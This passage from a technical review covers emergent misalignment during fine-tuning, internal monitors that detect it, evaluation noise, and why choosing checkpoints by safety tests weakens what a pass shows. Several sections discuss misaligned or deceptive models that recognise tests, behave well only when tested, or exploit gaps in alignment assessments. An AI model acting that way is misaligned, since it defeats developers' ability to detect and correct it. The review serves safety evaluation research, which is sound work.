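Zhang and colleagues then tested whether changing the learning-rate schedule could avoid this relationship. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the financial data with different schedules, including some that raised and lowered the rate repeatedly. If one schedule led to a different kind of solution, its run might have both lower training loss and better alignment than another run. They compared all pairs of runs and recorded the largest such exception. The table gives the results for a set of harmful questions, with harmlessness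 scored from 0 to 100.

| Number of questions | Largest exception (points) | Correlation between loss and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 15.7 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 9.6 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.57 |
| 320 | 2.1 | 0.75 |

One schedule seemed to offer a large improvement with 24 questions, but most of it was noise, since the largest exception with 320 questions was only about two points.

This is good evidence that changing the schedule does not break the link, but only for one model and one dataset. The average harmlessness score in these runs was about 22 out of 100, so the models were already badly misaligned. The comparison provides little evidence about the early part of training, where Schreiber and Goldstein found their safe checkpoints.

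Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for the link. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features, and found a feature that is active on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature caused misaligned answers in the original GPT-4o, and weakening it reduced them in the fine-tuned models. They suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. When the model is then fine-tuned on bad answers, acting more like a bad character makes those answers more probable, which lowers the training loss. This change also affects its answers on other subjects.

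They also rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect answers using reinforcement learning, which gave the model no reference answers to imitate. Misalignment increased as training continued. Later checkpoints were also less coherent, so the team reported results from the latest checkpoint that stayed below a limit on incoherent responses.

### How both results can be true

Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment often appeared after the model had learned the task, while Zhang and colleagues found that it usually grew as the model progressed on the training data. The two findings are compatible because a model can reach its best task score long before the loss stops falling.

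Suppose that writing insecure code depends on one token, and that training raises the probability of the insecure choice from 0.93 to 0.99. The loss on that token falls from 0.073 to 0.010, which is nearly three halvings. If misalignment followed the logarithm of this loss at 5 points per halving, the alignment score would drop by about 14 points while the task score rose by only six.

On this account, misalignment grows throughout training, and grows faster on prompts close to the training data. A test detects it once it exceeds the noise. Early stopping works when the model becomes good enough at the task before that point. When the model is trained on medical advice, the test questions are close to the training data, so the test detects misalignment sooner.

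Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, separated the behavioural changes during fine-tuning into different kinds. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, style and persona changed first and alignment declined last, near the end of training, with alignment accounting for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour. If so, a measure averaged over everything a model writes would barely reflect the decline. The late timing supports early stopping, although Schreiber and Goldstein's own safe checkpoints came on average about halfway through training.

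A direct test would record task success, held-out loss and misalignment at every checkpoint of the same runs, with enough questions to detect small gaps. If the gap were already growing before the task score levelled off, the gradual account would be right. If it stayed at zero and then rose, as it seems to have done in DeepSeek-V3.1, some models would really be safe for a period.

### Response length and realignment

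Surface features of the data can affect when behaviour appears to change. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They also tried the opposite order. During training, they regularly tested the model on eight harmless questions, sampling 50 answers to each.

The model became misaligned in the first phase. In the second, about 40 safe examples were enough to remove most of the misalignment, and in one version of the experiment it did not return when the risky training resumed. This looked like evidence that a little safe data gives lasting protection.

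Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and further risky training could misalign the model again. Wang and colleagues had also reported fast recovery, with misalignment falling to 0.1% after 35 updates on secure code and to 0.5% after 35 updates on correct health advice. Rao and colleagues' result is a reason to check whether length or another surface difference contributed to that recovery too.

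Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work claimed. Their results cast more doubt on the evidence for recovery than on the evidence for misalignment itself. When risky advice came first, the model became misaligned before it had seen any of the long safe answers, so the difference in length cannot explain that change. The experiment also used mainly one model and one dataset.

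### Can internal signals give a warning?

Testing every checkpoint for misalignment requires generating many answers and having a judge score them. Measuring a signal inside the model could take less work, and it might give a warning before the model's behaviour changes.

Rao and colleagues tested two signals that earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment. One was the size of the gradient, which determines how far each update would move the weights. The other was a sudden turn in the path of the LoRA weights. If $v_t$ is the vector of LoRA weights after update $t$, the turn is

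$$c_t = \cos(v_{t-5} - v_t,\; v_{t+5} - v_t)$$

A value of -1 means the weights are moving in a straight line, and 1 means they have reversed direction. The measure jumped around update 200 in the first phase of risky training, but this did not match the change in misaligned answers. In later phases, the jump did not recur, and the measure rose and fell whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The gradient was not a reliable warning sign either.

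Signals chosen for their connection to harmful behaviour have done better. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in the training data and measured the feature linked to morally questionable characters. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the score on the misalignment test was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues compared finished models, so their results do not show that the feature would become more active early in a single training run.

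*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that tracks seven directions in a model's internal activity, each related to some aspect of alignment. The tests used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Across 468 checkpoints from three held-out datasets, the monitor missed 1.8% of the cases it should have flagged and gave false alarms in 2.0% of the others. On a fourth dataset, harmless fine-tuning also caused large movements along these directions, but the overall pattern still distinguished it from dangerous fine-tuning.

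These results may differ from Rao and colleagues' because gradient size and turns in the weights measure how the weights are changing, whatever the model is learning, while the other signals measure movement towards particular behaviours. But a signal found with one dataset may fail on another. Li and colleagues extracted a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. This increased misalignment, although removing the medical model's own direction reduced it.

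### What this means for stopping by loss

Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss would probably not have avoided misalignment in the insecure-code runs. Those runs made a single pass through the data, and validation loss in fine-tuning usually reaches its minimum after one or two passes, so this rule would tend to select a checkpoint near the end, after most of the safe stopping points. If the validation examples came from the same source as the training data, their reference answers would also contain insecure code, and a model would lower its validation loss by becoming more likely to write it.

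A developer could instead decide in advance how well the model needs to perform the task and keep the first checkpoint that meets that target. In the first DeepSeek-V3.1 run, a target of 90% would have ended training by about update 8 of 40. With medical advice, the same approach would probably have produced a misaligned model.

Lowering the learning rate may have a similar effect to stopping early. Schreiber and Goldstein could not access GPT-4o's intermediate checkpoints through OpenAI's service, so they trained the model at 3% of the default learning rate. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, while the alignment gap fell from 2.38 points to 0.56, so nearly a quarter of the gap remained. The lower rate may have left the model at an earlier point on the same training path, with a higher training loss.

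Changing the training objective can weaken the link between loss and misalignment. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) identified internal features that control misaligned behaviour and penalised the model for strengthening them during fine-tuning. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without making the model worse at the task. But misalignment returned when fine-tuning continued for long enough, apparently because the model began to use other features.

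All of Schreiber and Goldstein's stopping points also depended on a second model trained on a clean version of the same data. A developer who does not know that a dataset contains insecure code will not have that second model. They could compare against the model before fine-tuning instead, but fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety, so if safety declined, the developer could not tell whether bad data or fine-tuning itself had caused it.

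## How reliably can behavioural tests find a better checkpoint?

A developer can use a behavioural test of a few hundred questions to reject a poor checkpoint, but the test is usually too noisy to find the best of several good ones. Across 81 fine-tuning runs, choosing the checkpoint with the most correct answers worked better than choosing by validation loss, but not clearly better than keeping the last checkpoint. Tests for rare harms need thousands of trials per checkpoint.

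### How much a score varies by chance

A test score is an estimate of how often the model would be right on all questions of the same kind. If a checkpoint answers a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 70% on 300 questions, this is 2.6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 75%.

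The differences between checkpoints are often no larger than this. In 75 fine-tuning runs by Chang and colleagues, the median gap between the best and worst checkpoints of a run was 3.5 points, and the best checkpoint scored on average only 0.97 points above the last. These figures probably overstate the real differences, because they use the highest and lowest of many noisy scores.

If two checkpoints with scores near 70% each answer a different set of 300 questions, the standard error of the gap between them is 3.7 points. It is much smaller if they answer the same questions, because checkpoints from one run tend to find the same questions hard. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends computing the standard error from the difference on each question:

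$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(s_A - s_B)}{n}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two checkpoints' scores on a question. Suppose that A and B get the same result on 270 of 300 questions, only A is right on 12, and only B is right on 18. B leads by 2 points, and the paired standard error is 1.8 points, about half the unpaired figure. The lead could still easily be chance.

With this level of disagreement, a 300-question test ranks the better checkpoint first about 95% of the time if it is really 3 points better, but only about 71% of the time if it is 1 point better. For a one-point gap to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, the developer would need about 3,800 questions if both checkpoints answered the same ones, or about 16,000 per checkpoint if they answered different ones.

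These formulas assume that questions are independent, but many tests contain groups of related questions, such as several about the same passage. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test of this kind, was 1.34 points after accounting for the groups, compared with 0.44 without. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small.

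### Noise from questions and noise from answers

A score also varies because a model can give different answers to the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Collecting more answers per question reduces only the prediction noise. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. In that example, collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of the score, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

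When Wang compared similar models on the same questions, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. One example compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per task, the gap between the runs was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors, which is strong evidence of a real difference.

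Such averaging can show that one stretch of a run, or one run, is better than another, but not which of the five checkpoints is best. A smooth curve of test scores can also give false confidence, because every checkpoint answers the same questions. If those questions happen to favour one run, its curve will stay above the other run's throughout training.

### Why the highest score is too high

A developer who picks the checkpoint with the highest score tends to pick one that was lucky. Suppose that ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 70% and that each is tested on a different set of 300 questions. The highest score will be about 74% on average. If they all answer the same questions, and any two of them get different results on 10% of those questions, the highest score will be only about 72% on average. Sharing questions reduces this overestimate as well as the noise in comparisons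 between checkpoints. An easy set of questions would still raise all ten scores together.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect for public model rankings. They repeatedly drew random samples of a test's tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the whole test. On SWE-bench Verified, where 173 models had attempted 500 tasks, they estimated that the leading score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

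Xu and colleagues checked their correction by ranking models on half of each test's tasks and scoring them on the other half. Across 14 tests, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving the bias takes four times as many tasks.

The bias can be much larger when a developer uses a small test repeatedly. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had models rewrite their own instructions and keep each change that scored better. When they used 16 questions to choose the changes, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on held-out questions. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher. The candidates were instructions rather than checkpoints, but the same bias can arise if a developer tests every new checkpoint on the same few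 questions.

### A direct comparison of selection rules

Chang and colleagues tested how much real improvement checkpoint selection can bring. They fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 2,700 mathematics or commonsense examples. Most runs made about three passes through the data, and the longest made about nine. They chose a checkpoint from each run using roughly 300 validation examples, then scored it on separate test questions, such as the 1,319 in GSM8K.

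Across 75 runs, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss scored 0.76 points below the last checkpoint (95% interval: 0.22 to 1.32 points below). This gap is smaller than in several of the single studies described earlier, perhaps partly because most of the 75 runs were short.

They then compared the loss with two behavioural rules over 81 runs, the original 75 plus six more. One rule chose the checkpoint with the most correct generated answers. The other, checkpoint agreement, needs no answer key. The table shows differences in test accuracy, with 95% intervals in brackets.

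| Chosen by | Compared with choosing by loss (points) | Compared with the last checkpoint (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | +0.74 (0.38 to 1.14) | -0.01 (-0.27 to 0.24) |
| Agreement | +0.90 (0.50 to 1.33) | +0.14 (-0.05 to 0.32) |

Both rules did clearly better than choosing by loss, but neither did clearly better than using the last checkpoint. Given the intervals, an average gain of more than about a third of a point over the last checkpoint is unlikely in runs like these, though larger gains remain possible in particular settings. In a related analysis of 60 mathematics runs, choosing by correct answers helped on average in 9 of 19 combinations of model, task and settings, and hurt in the other 10.

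Chang and colleagues split the test questions of each run into two halves and chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half. That checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 points on the questions used to choose it, but by only 0.05 points on the other half. Nearly all of the apparent gain came from choosing and scoring the checkpoint on the same questions, even though each half had at least 250 questions.

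### Do more validation questions help?

Chang and colleagues also varied the number of validation examples in the 60 mathematics runs. The table shows the change in test accuracy compared with the last checkpoint.

| Validation examples | Correct answers (points) | Agreement (points) | Validation loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | -0.31 | -0.14 | -0.75 |
| 128 | -0.17 | 0.00 | -0.72 |
| 305 to 313 | +0.01 | +0.15 | -0.70 |

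With only 32 examples, a developer would probably do better to skip the test and keep the last checkpoint. A test that small makes the choice partly random, and a random checkpoint from a run is often an early one that has learned less. More examples improved both behavioural rules by about 0.3 points but hardly changed the results of choosing by loss. This suggests that the loss tends to favour the wrong checkpoint even when it is measured precisely, so noise is not its main problem.

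Two other experiments gave similar results. In 12 new commonsense runs, choosing the checkpoint with the most correct answers on 1,024 questions gave a score 1.05 points higher than choosing by loss, but only 0.09 points higher than keeping the last checkpoint, with an interval that included zero. With 1,024 separate GSM8K questions, the gain over the last checkpoint was 0.35 points, with an interval from -0.36 to 1.34. A larger test could therefore give a useful gain, but the evidence does not establish one.

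The last checkpoint may have been unusually hard to beat in these experiments. The learning rate fell steadily until the end of each run, which tends to make late checkpoints more stable, and the test questions closely matched the training task. The experiments covered models of up to 14 billion parameters and used greedy decoding. They don't show that the last checkpoint is best at refusing requests, at following instructions outside the training task, or as a starting point for further training. Checkpoints can get worse in all three respects late in a run.

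### Agreement between checkpoints

Checkpoint agreement uses the answers of the whole run as a substitute for an answer key. For each question, the developer finds the most common answer among all $T$ checkpoints, $a^*(x)$. A checkpoint's score is the share of questions on which its own answer $a_t(x)$ matches:

$$s_{\text{agr}}(c_t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}[a_t(x) = a^*(x)]$$

If five checkpoints answer 12, 12, 15, 12 and 9 to a problem, the three that answered 12 each get a point. This works when checkpoints agree on right answers more than on wrong ones, as they often do in mathematics. It also rewards a checkpoint for being typical of its run, so it may favour a stable checkpoint over one that was briefly good or bad.

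The same property is a weakness when most checkpoints share a mistake, because a checkpoint that has learned to avoid it would lose a point for answering correctly. If most checkpoints complied with a harmful request, for example, the rule would favour compliance. Agreement also requires answers that a program can match, so it suits short answers better than essays. It can reduce the cost of labelling, but the developer still has to generate an answer from every checkpoint.

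### Using a test score to stop training

Apicella and colleagues found that metrics such as accuracy were less reliable for stopping a run than for ranking its checkpoints. In their experiments with small classifiers on tabular data, they trained each model for up to 20,000 epochs and compared the chosen checkpoint's test score with the best test score at any epoch. Early stopping used a patience of 20 epochs.

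The next table gives results for models trained with cross-entropy. Each figure is the 95th percentile of the relative shortfall, so about one run in 20 did worse. The target metric is the score the developer wants to maximise. Macro-F1 gives every class equal weight, and the Matthews correlation coefficient accounts for every kind of classification error.

| Target metric | Full run, chosen by loss (%) | Full run, chosen by target metric (%) | Early stop by loss (%) | Early stop by target metric (%) |
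|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 12.5 | 10.4 | 17.1 | 19.8 |
| Macro-F1 | 31.2 | 17.1 | 33.5 | 43.4 |
| Matthews correlation | 16.5 | 10.7 | 18.5 | 32.4 |

Choosing by the target metric gave the smaller shortfall on all three measures after a full run, but the larger one when that metric also decided when to stop training. A likely reason is that accuracy can stay flat while a model improves, especially on a small validation set. The smallest datasets had only about 135 validation examples, so one more correct answer changed the score by 0.7 percentage points. Apicella and colleagues did not count a tie as an improvement.

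The pattern was different for images. When networks trained with cross-entropy on two image datasets were stopped early, their accuracy fell short by 3.0% if accuracy was used to decide when to stop, and by 18.3% if the loss was used. None of the experiments used language models, so the figures don't transfer directly to them, but they do support finishing the planned run if the budget allows.

### Scores that rise and fall during pretraining

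Scores on behavioural tests keep fluctuating during pretraining, long after the early, rapid improvement. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, tested checkpoints of seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, pretrained on about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and code. The largest model's scores rose and fell throughout training in all nine task categories except machine translation. The model often answered a question correctly at one checkpoint, wrongly at the next and correctly again later. Larger models were not reliably more stable than smaller ones.

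Over the last fifth of training, the 13-billion-parameter model's average score on multiple-choice questions was 50.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points between checkpoints. A developer who chose a checkpoint only by its score could easily pick a temporary peak. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that ARC Challenge scores spanned 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of one-billion-parameter models.

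A developer can combine neighbouring checkpoints instead of choosing among them. Nishida and colleagues tried averaging the weights of 2 to 20 consecutive checkpoints, and also tried taking a majority vote of the separate models on each answer.

Their theoretical argument for averaging starts from the fact that neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights. If the score $L$ changes almost linearly over such small distances, then

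$$L(\bar\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta_i)$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the average of the weights $\theta_i$. The combined model's score is then close to the mean of the individual scores, so temporary rises and falls partly cancel. This explains greater stability but not a higher average score, which needs some departure from the straight-line approximation.

In the experiments, averaging slightly improved both the scores and their stability. With one group size, it raised the 13-billion-parameter model's overall score over the last fifth of training from 47.7% to 48.3% and reduced the standard deviation from 0.6 to 0.4 points. Averaging raised scores more than voting did, but voting kept individual answers more stable. Voting also requires running every model in the group on every question, and the team could use it only on questions with a few fixed options.

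Nishida and colleagues did not test fine-tuned models, so a developer who averages fine-tuning checkpoints should test the result as a new model. Averaging also can't remove slower changes that affect all the averaged checkpoints, which may be why it only partly smoothed the swings in generalisation in Olmo 3.

Heineman and colleagues suggest a way to choose the tests. For each test, they divide the spread of scores between models by the variation in scores among the last checkpoints of a single run. A test with a high ratio separates good models from bad ones, and its scores vary little by chance. On some benchmarks, they found that a subset with fewer than half the questions gave more reliable decisions than the full set.

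### How many trials does a rare harm need?

A rare failure needs a different calculation, because most tests of ordinary size will not contain one. If a model fails in a share $p$ of independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

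By the rule of three, if a checkpoint has no failures in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how often an unsafe model would pass tests of different sizes. The smallest test in the paper's table has 520 prompts, the same number as AdvBench.

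| True failure rate | No failures in 520 trials (%) | No failures in 2,100 trials (%) | No failures in 10,000 trials (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9 | 81.1 | 36.8 |

A test of 520 prompts gives quite a lot of information about failures that occur once in 100 requests, but little about rarer ones. Rare failures still matter in a widely used model. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of requests to estimate total failures. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a million requests would produce about 1,000 failures.

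A test with no failures is weaker evidence when the developer uses it to choose among several checkpoints. Suppose ten checkpoints each fail on average once in 1,000 trials, and the developer tests each one on a separate set of 3,000 prompts. Each has a 5% chance of passing without a failure, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A developer who then keeps a checkpoint that passed cannot claim 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Reducing that 40% chance to 5% would take about 5,300 trials per checkpoint.

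Comparing two failure rates also takes many prompts. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. A developer can't expect to rank similar checkpoints by how often they cause rare harms using only a few hundred prompts.

The number of independent trials may be much smaller than the number of responses. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that one to three responses per prompt can miss failures that appear with more sampling. Repeated sampling is therefore useful, but ten responses to each of 300 prompts are not equivalent to 3,000 different requests. If groups of $m$ responses have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of trials is roughly

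$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 responses are worth about 1,600 independent ones.

The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test, and only if the model behaves the same way in testing as in use. Mistakes by the judge model weaken it further. If the judge has an 80% chance of catching each failure, it takes about 3,750 trials with no detected failures, instead of 3,000, to support the same bound.

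Skilled attackers can sometimes provide stronger evidence than ordinary prompts, with far fewer trials. Kaur gives a made-up example of a red-team campaign that would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model but only 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failed campaign would then cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the two models' failure rates on ordinary prompts were 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide the same evidence. But the developer has to know both of the campaign's success rates, and an attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models provides no evidence when it fails.

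### A testing budget for ten checkpoints

These calculations support running small tests on every checkpoint and large tests on only a few. The following budget is an example for a run with ten checkpoints. The safety prompts include both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound alarming, except in the final stage, where all 3,000 are harmful requests.

| Stage | Checkpoints | Task questions for each | Safety prompts for each | Total responses |
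|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 10 | 300 | 300 | 6,000 |
| Finalists | 3 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 7,500 |
| Fresh test, chosen checkpoint | 1 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| Fresh test, last checkpoint for comparison | 1 | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |

The total is 19,500 responses, compared with 45,000 if each of the ten checkpoints were given 1,500 task questions and 3,000 safety prompts. Tests that use long agent tasks may have to use fewer of them, which would leave more uncertainty at every stage.

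In the screen, all ten checkpoints answer the same questions. The aim is to remove those that are clearly worse, so the developer should give little weight to gaps of a point or two. The last checkpoint should be one of the three finalists unless it fails badly, because Chang and colleagues' results make it a strong default. Validation loss is easy to add and can help reveal a broken checkpoint.

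The finalists then answer new questions. If two of them score differently on 10% of the 1,500 task questions, the paired standard error is 0.8 points, so a gap of about 1.6 points would be fairly convincing. If no finalist is clearly ahead of the last checkpoint on the task or on safety, the developer can keep the last checkpoint. The winner's score will still be slightly too high, by about half a point on average if all three finalists are equally good.

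The fresh test removes this bias because its questions played no part in the choice. It also needs to be large. In Hu and Tang's experiments, a comparison on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. On the safety prompts, no failures in 3,000 independent trials would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1 in 1,000, and a single failure would raise it to about 1 in 630. If the chosen checkpoint fails and the developer turns to the runner-up, the runner-up needs a new set of prompts, or the final test becomes another round of selection.

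After training the chosen checkpoint further, the developer can sometimes safely reuse its answers from the selection test to check whether the update is an improvement. Because the checkpoint was chosen for its high score on those questions, that score is probably too high, which tends to make the update look worse than it is. In *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, Chen and Li (2026) prove that reusing the answers keeps the chance of approving an update that brings no improvement at or below 5%, provided that the developer fixed the plan for the update before seeing the selection scores. With 256 new responses, the developer gets 256 paired comparisons instead of 128, because the old checkpoint doesn't have to answer again. Reusing the answers would be unsafe for comparing the chosen checkpoint with the last one, because the inflated score would then favour the checkpoint the developer has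 already chosen.

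## What goes wrong when checkpoints are chosen by safety tests?

Choosing a checkpoint by a safety test makes a pass on that test weaker evidence of safety. The evidence weakens only a little if the developer rejects a few unrelated models and keeps one that passes, but it weakens a lot if the developer searches many checkpoints of one run for a pass or changes the training until the model passes. If models can recognise tests, selection can also favour a checkpoint that behaves well only when it is being tested.

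### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 10% of training attempts produce an aligned model, meaning one that really has the goals its developers intended. A test gives the right verdict 90% of the time, whether or not the model is aligned. On average, 100 attempts then give these results:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned models | 9 | 1 |
| Misaligned models | 9 | 81 |

Half of the 18 models that pass are aligned, so a pass raises the probability of alignment from 10% to 50%.

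Now suppose the developer discards every model that fails and tries a new training method until one passes. This takes 5.6 attempts on average. If the attempts are independent, the model that passes is still 50% likely to be aligned, because it is a random draw from the models that pass.

Bayes' rule gives the general result. If $A$ means that a model is aligned and $T$ that it passes the test, then

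$$\frac{P(A\mid T)}{P(\neg A\mid T)} = \frac{P(T\mid A)}{P(T\mid \neg A)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the strength of the test, which is 9 in this example. The second is the odds of alignment before the test, which are 1 to 9.

### Selecting by a test or training on it

The developer could instead add a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. Suppose that a small change to the weights is enough to make a misaligned model pass while it stays misaligned. Training will probably find that change, since it is the shortest route to a lower penalty. Nearly every model would then pass, and a pass would leave the probability of alignment at about 10%. (The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the 10% depends on a guess about what training would do.)

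This is the main argument for using an alignment test only to accept or reject finished models. Developers discard a rejected model instead of adjusting it until it passes. In practice, developers fall somewhere between the two cases. They use the scores of earlier attempts to decide what to try next, and they often look for the highest score instead of an acceptable one, so their choices depend more on the test's flaws.

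Training on a test can still be better than using it only for selection. Training can weaken the test but also make more of the models aligned, and the probability that a passing model is aligned depends on both. Suppose that training on the test makes it useless, so that every model passes, but raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%. A model that passes is then 60% likely to be aligned, compared with 50% under selection alone. If the share rises only to 30%, selection alone is better.

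Training on a test is more likely to help early in a run, when the model may not yet be able to fake a good result and its values may still be easy to change. A developer can also use the test on trial runs to learn which training methods tend to fail, then drop them. This makes better use of the results than drawing again from the same list.

Selection also achieves little when aligned models are rare and the test is poor. If 1% of attempts produce an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. Several tests can do much better if their errors are independent. If 10% of attempts produce an aligned model and three such tests are each as good as the one in the first example, a model that passes all three is about 99% likely to be aligned.

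### When attempts share the same flaw

Separate training attempts are rarely independent. The same people often design them, using similar data and methods, so if one fails for a deep reason, the others may fail for the same reason.

Suppose two situations are equally likely. In the first, 20% of attempts produce an aligned model, and in the second, none do. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first attempt is still 50% likely to be aligned. But each failure makes the second situation more likely. If ten attempts fail and the eleventh passes, the eleventh model is only about 19% likely to be aligned. A developer who always continues until a model passes gets an aligned one 35% of the time, not 50%.

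The number of failures before a pass is therefore part of the evidence. A developer who reports only the final pass leaves it out.

### Twenty checkpoints from one run

The checkpoints of a single run are even more alike. Suppose that a run is misaligned from beginning to end, and that each of its 20 checkpoints has an independent 10% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is

$$1-0.9^{20} = 0.88$$

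The earlier example allowed repeated attempts because each had its own chance of being aligned. Here, extra checkpoints only add chances of a false pass. If 10% of runs are aligned throughout and the rest are misaligned throughout, learning that at least one of a run's 20 checkpoints passed raises the probability that the run is aligned from 10% to just 11%.

The complete set of results would be much more informative than a single pass. If the results were independent, an aligned run would pass about 18 of the 20 tests and a misaligned run about two. Testing many checkpoints is useful if the developer keeps all the results, but harmful if the developer looks for one pass and ignores the rest.

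Real checkpoints are not independent, because they share most of their training and usually face the same test questions. This lowers the chance that at least one misaligned checkpoint passes by luck. That chance would be 41% if the 20 checkpoints behaved like five independent ones, and 10% if they all behaved identically.

The same similarity makes a long series of passes less reassuring. If all 20 checkpoints behave identically, 20 passes give no more evidence than one, and the probability of alignment is 50%. A misaligned model that exploits a gap in the test may do so at every checkpoint, and the developer needs a different kind of test to find the gap. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, an early-stopped Qwen model passed the ordinary alignment test but behaved badly under hostile prompts.

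### How Anthropic tests snapshots

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes tests on many snapshots, the company's word for checkpoints. For dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, Anthropic tested several snapshots with safety training, several without it, and the final release candidates. Different snapshots were strongest in different areas. The company included every snapshot's scores in the report its leaders used to decide which safeguards the models needed.

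Testing more snapshots makes an assessment more cautious if decision-makers go by the most dangerous result, because chance tends to make the model look more dangerous than it is. But if a developer searches for a snapshot that passes a test of good behaviour, chance tends to make the chosen snapshot look better behaved than it is.

Anthropic also tested for harmful responses throughout fine-tuning, and its experts passed their findings to the training team, which used them to improve later versions. The card's description of the release decision explains who makes it and what evidence they see, but gives no rule for choosing one snapshot over another.

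Critics argued that if a company keeps adjusting a model until it passes most of its tests, the released model is bound to pass, whether or not it is aligned. A deceptive model that recognised the tests would pass, and so would a model that had learned to behave well only in the tested situations.

Anthropic researchers replied that they had not tuned the model heavily against the alignment assessment, and that many of their tests adapted to the model's behaviour instead of following a fixed list of questions. They had not meant the assessment to prove the model was safe, and relied more on the model's limited ability to cause catastrophic harm. They also argued that a deceptive model would probably have revealed its deception at some earlier snapshot. This argument is stronger than pointing to the final pass because it uses the whole series of results. It weakens as models get better at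 hiding their behaviour, and the researchers accepted that their methods would not be enough for models that could hide it reliably.

### Keeping tests separate from training

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) discusses this problem for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, and calls it "Goodharting". The name comes from Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Anthropic warns that a model can overfit to an evaluation even without training on its questions, if developers often change the training in response to the results.

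The company describes its safeguard as a split into three parts:

| Part | What it contains | How Anthropic uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Monitoring of training and deployment, and alignment audits | To discover problems |
| Validation | A simple, fixed evaluation that recreates a discovered problem | To compare possible fixes |
| Training | Different data, designed to correct the problem | To change the model |

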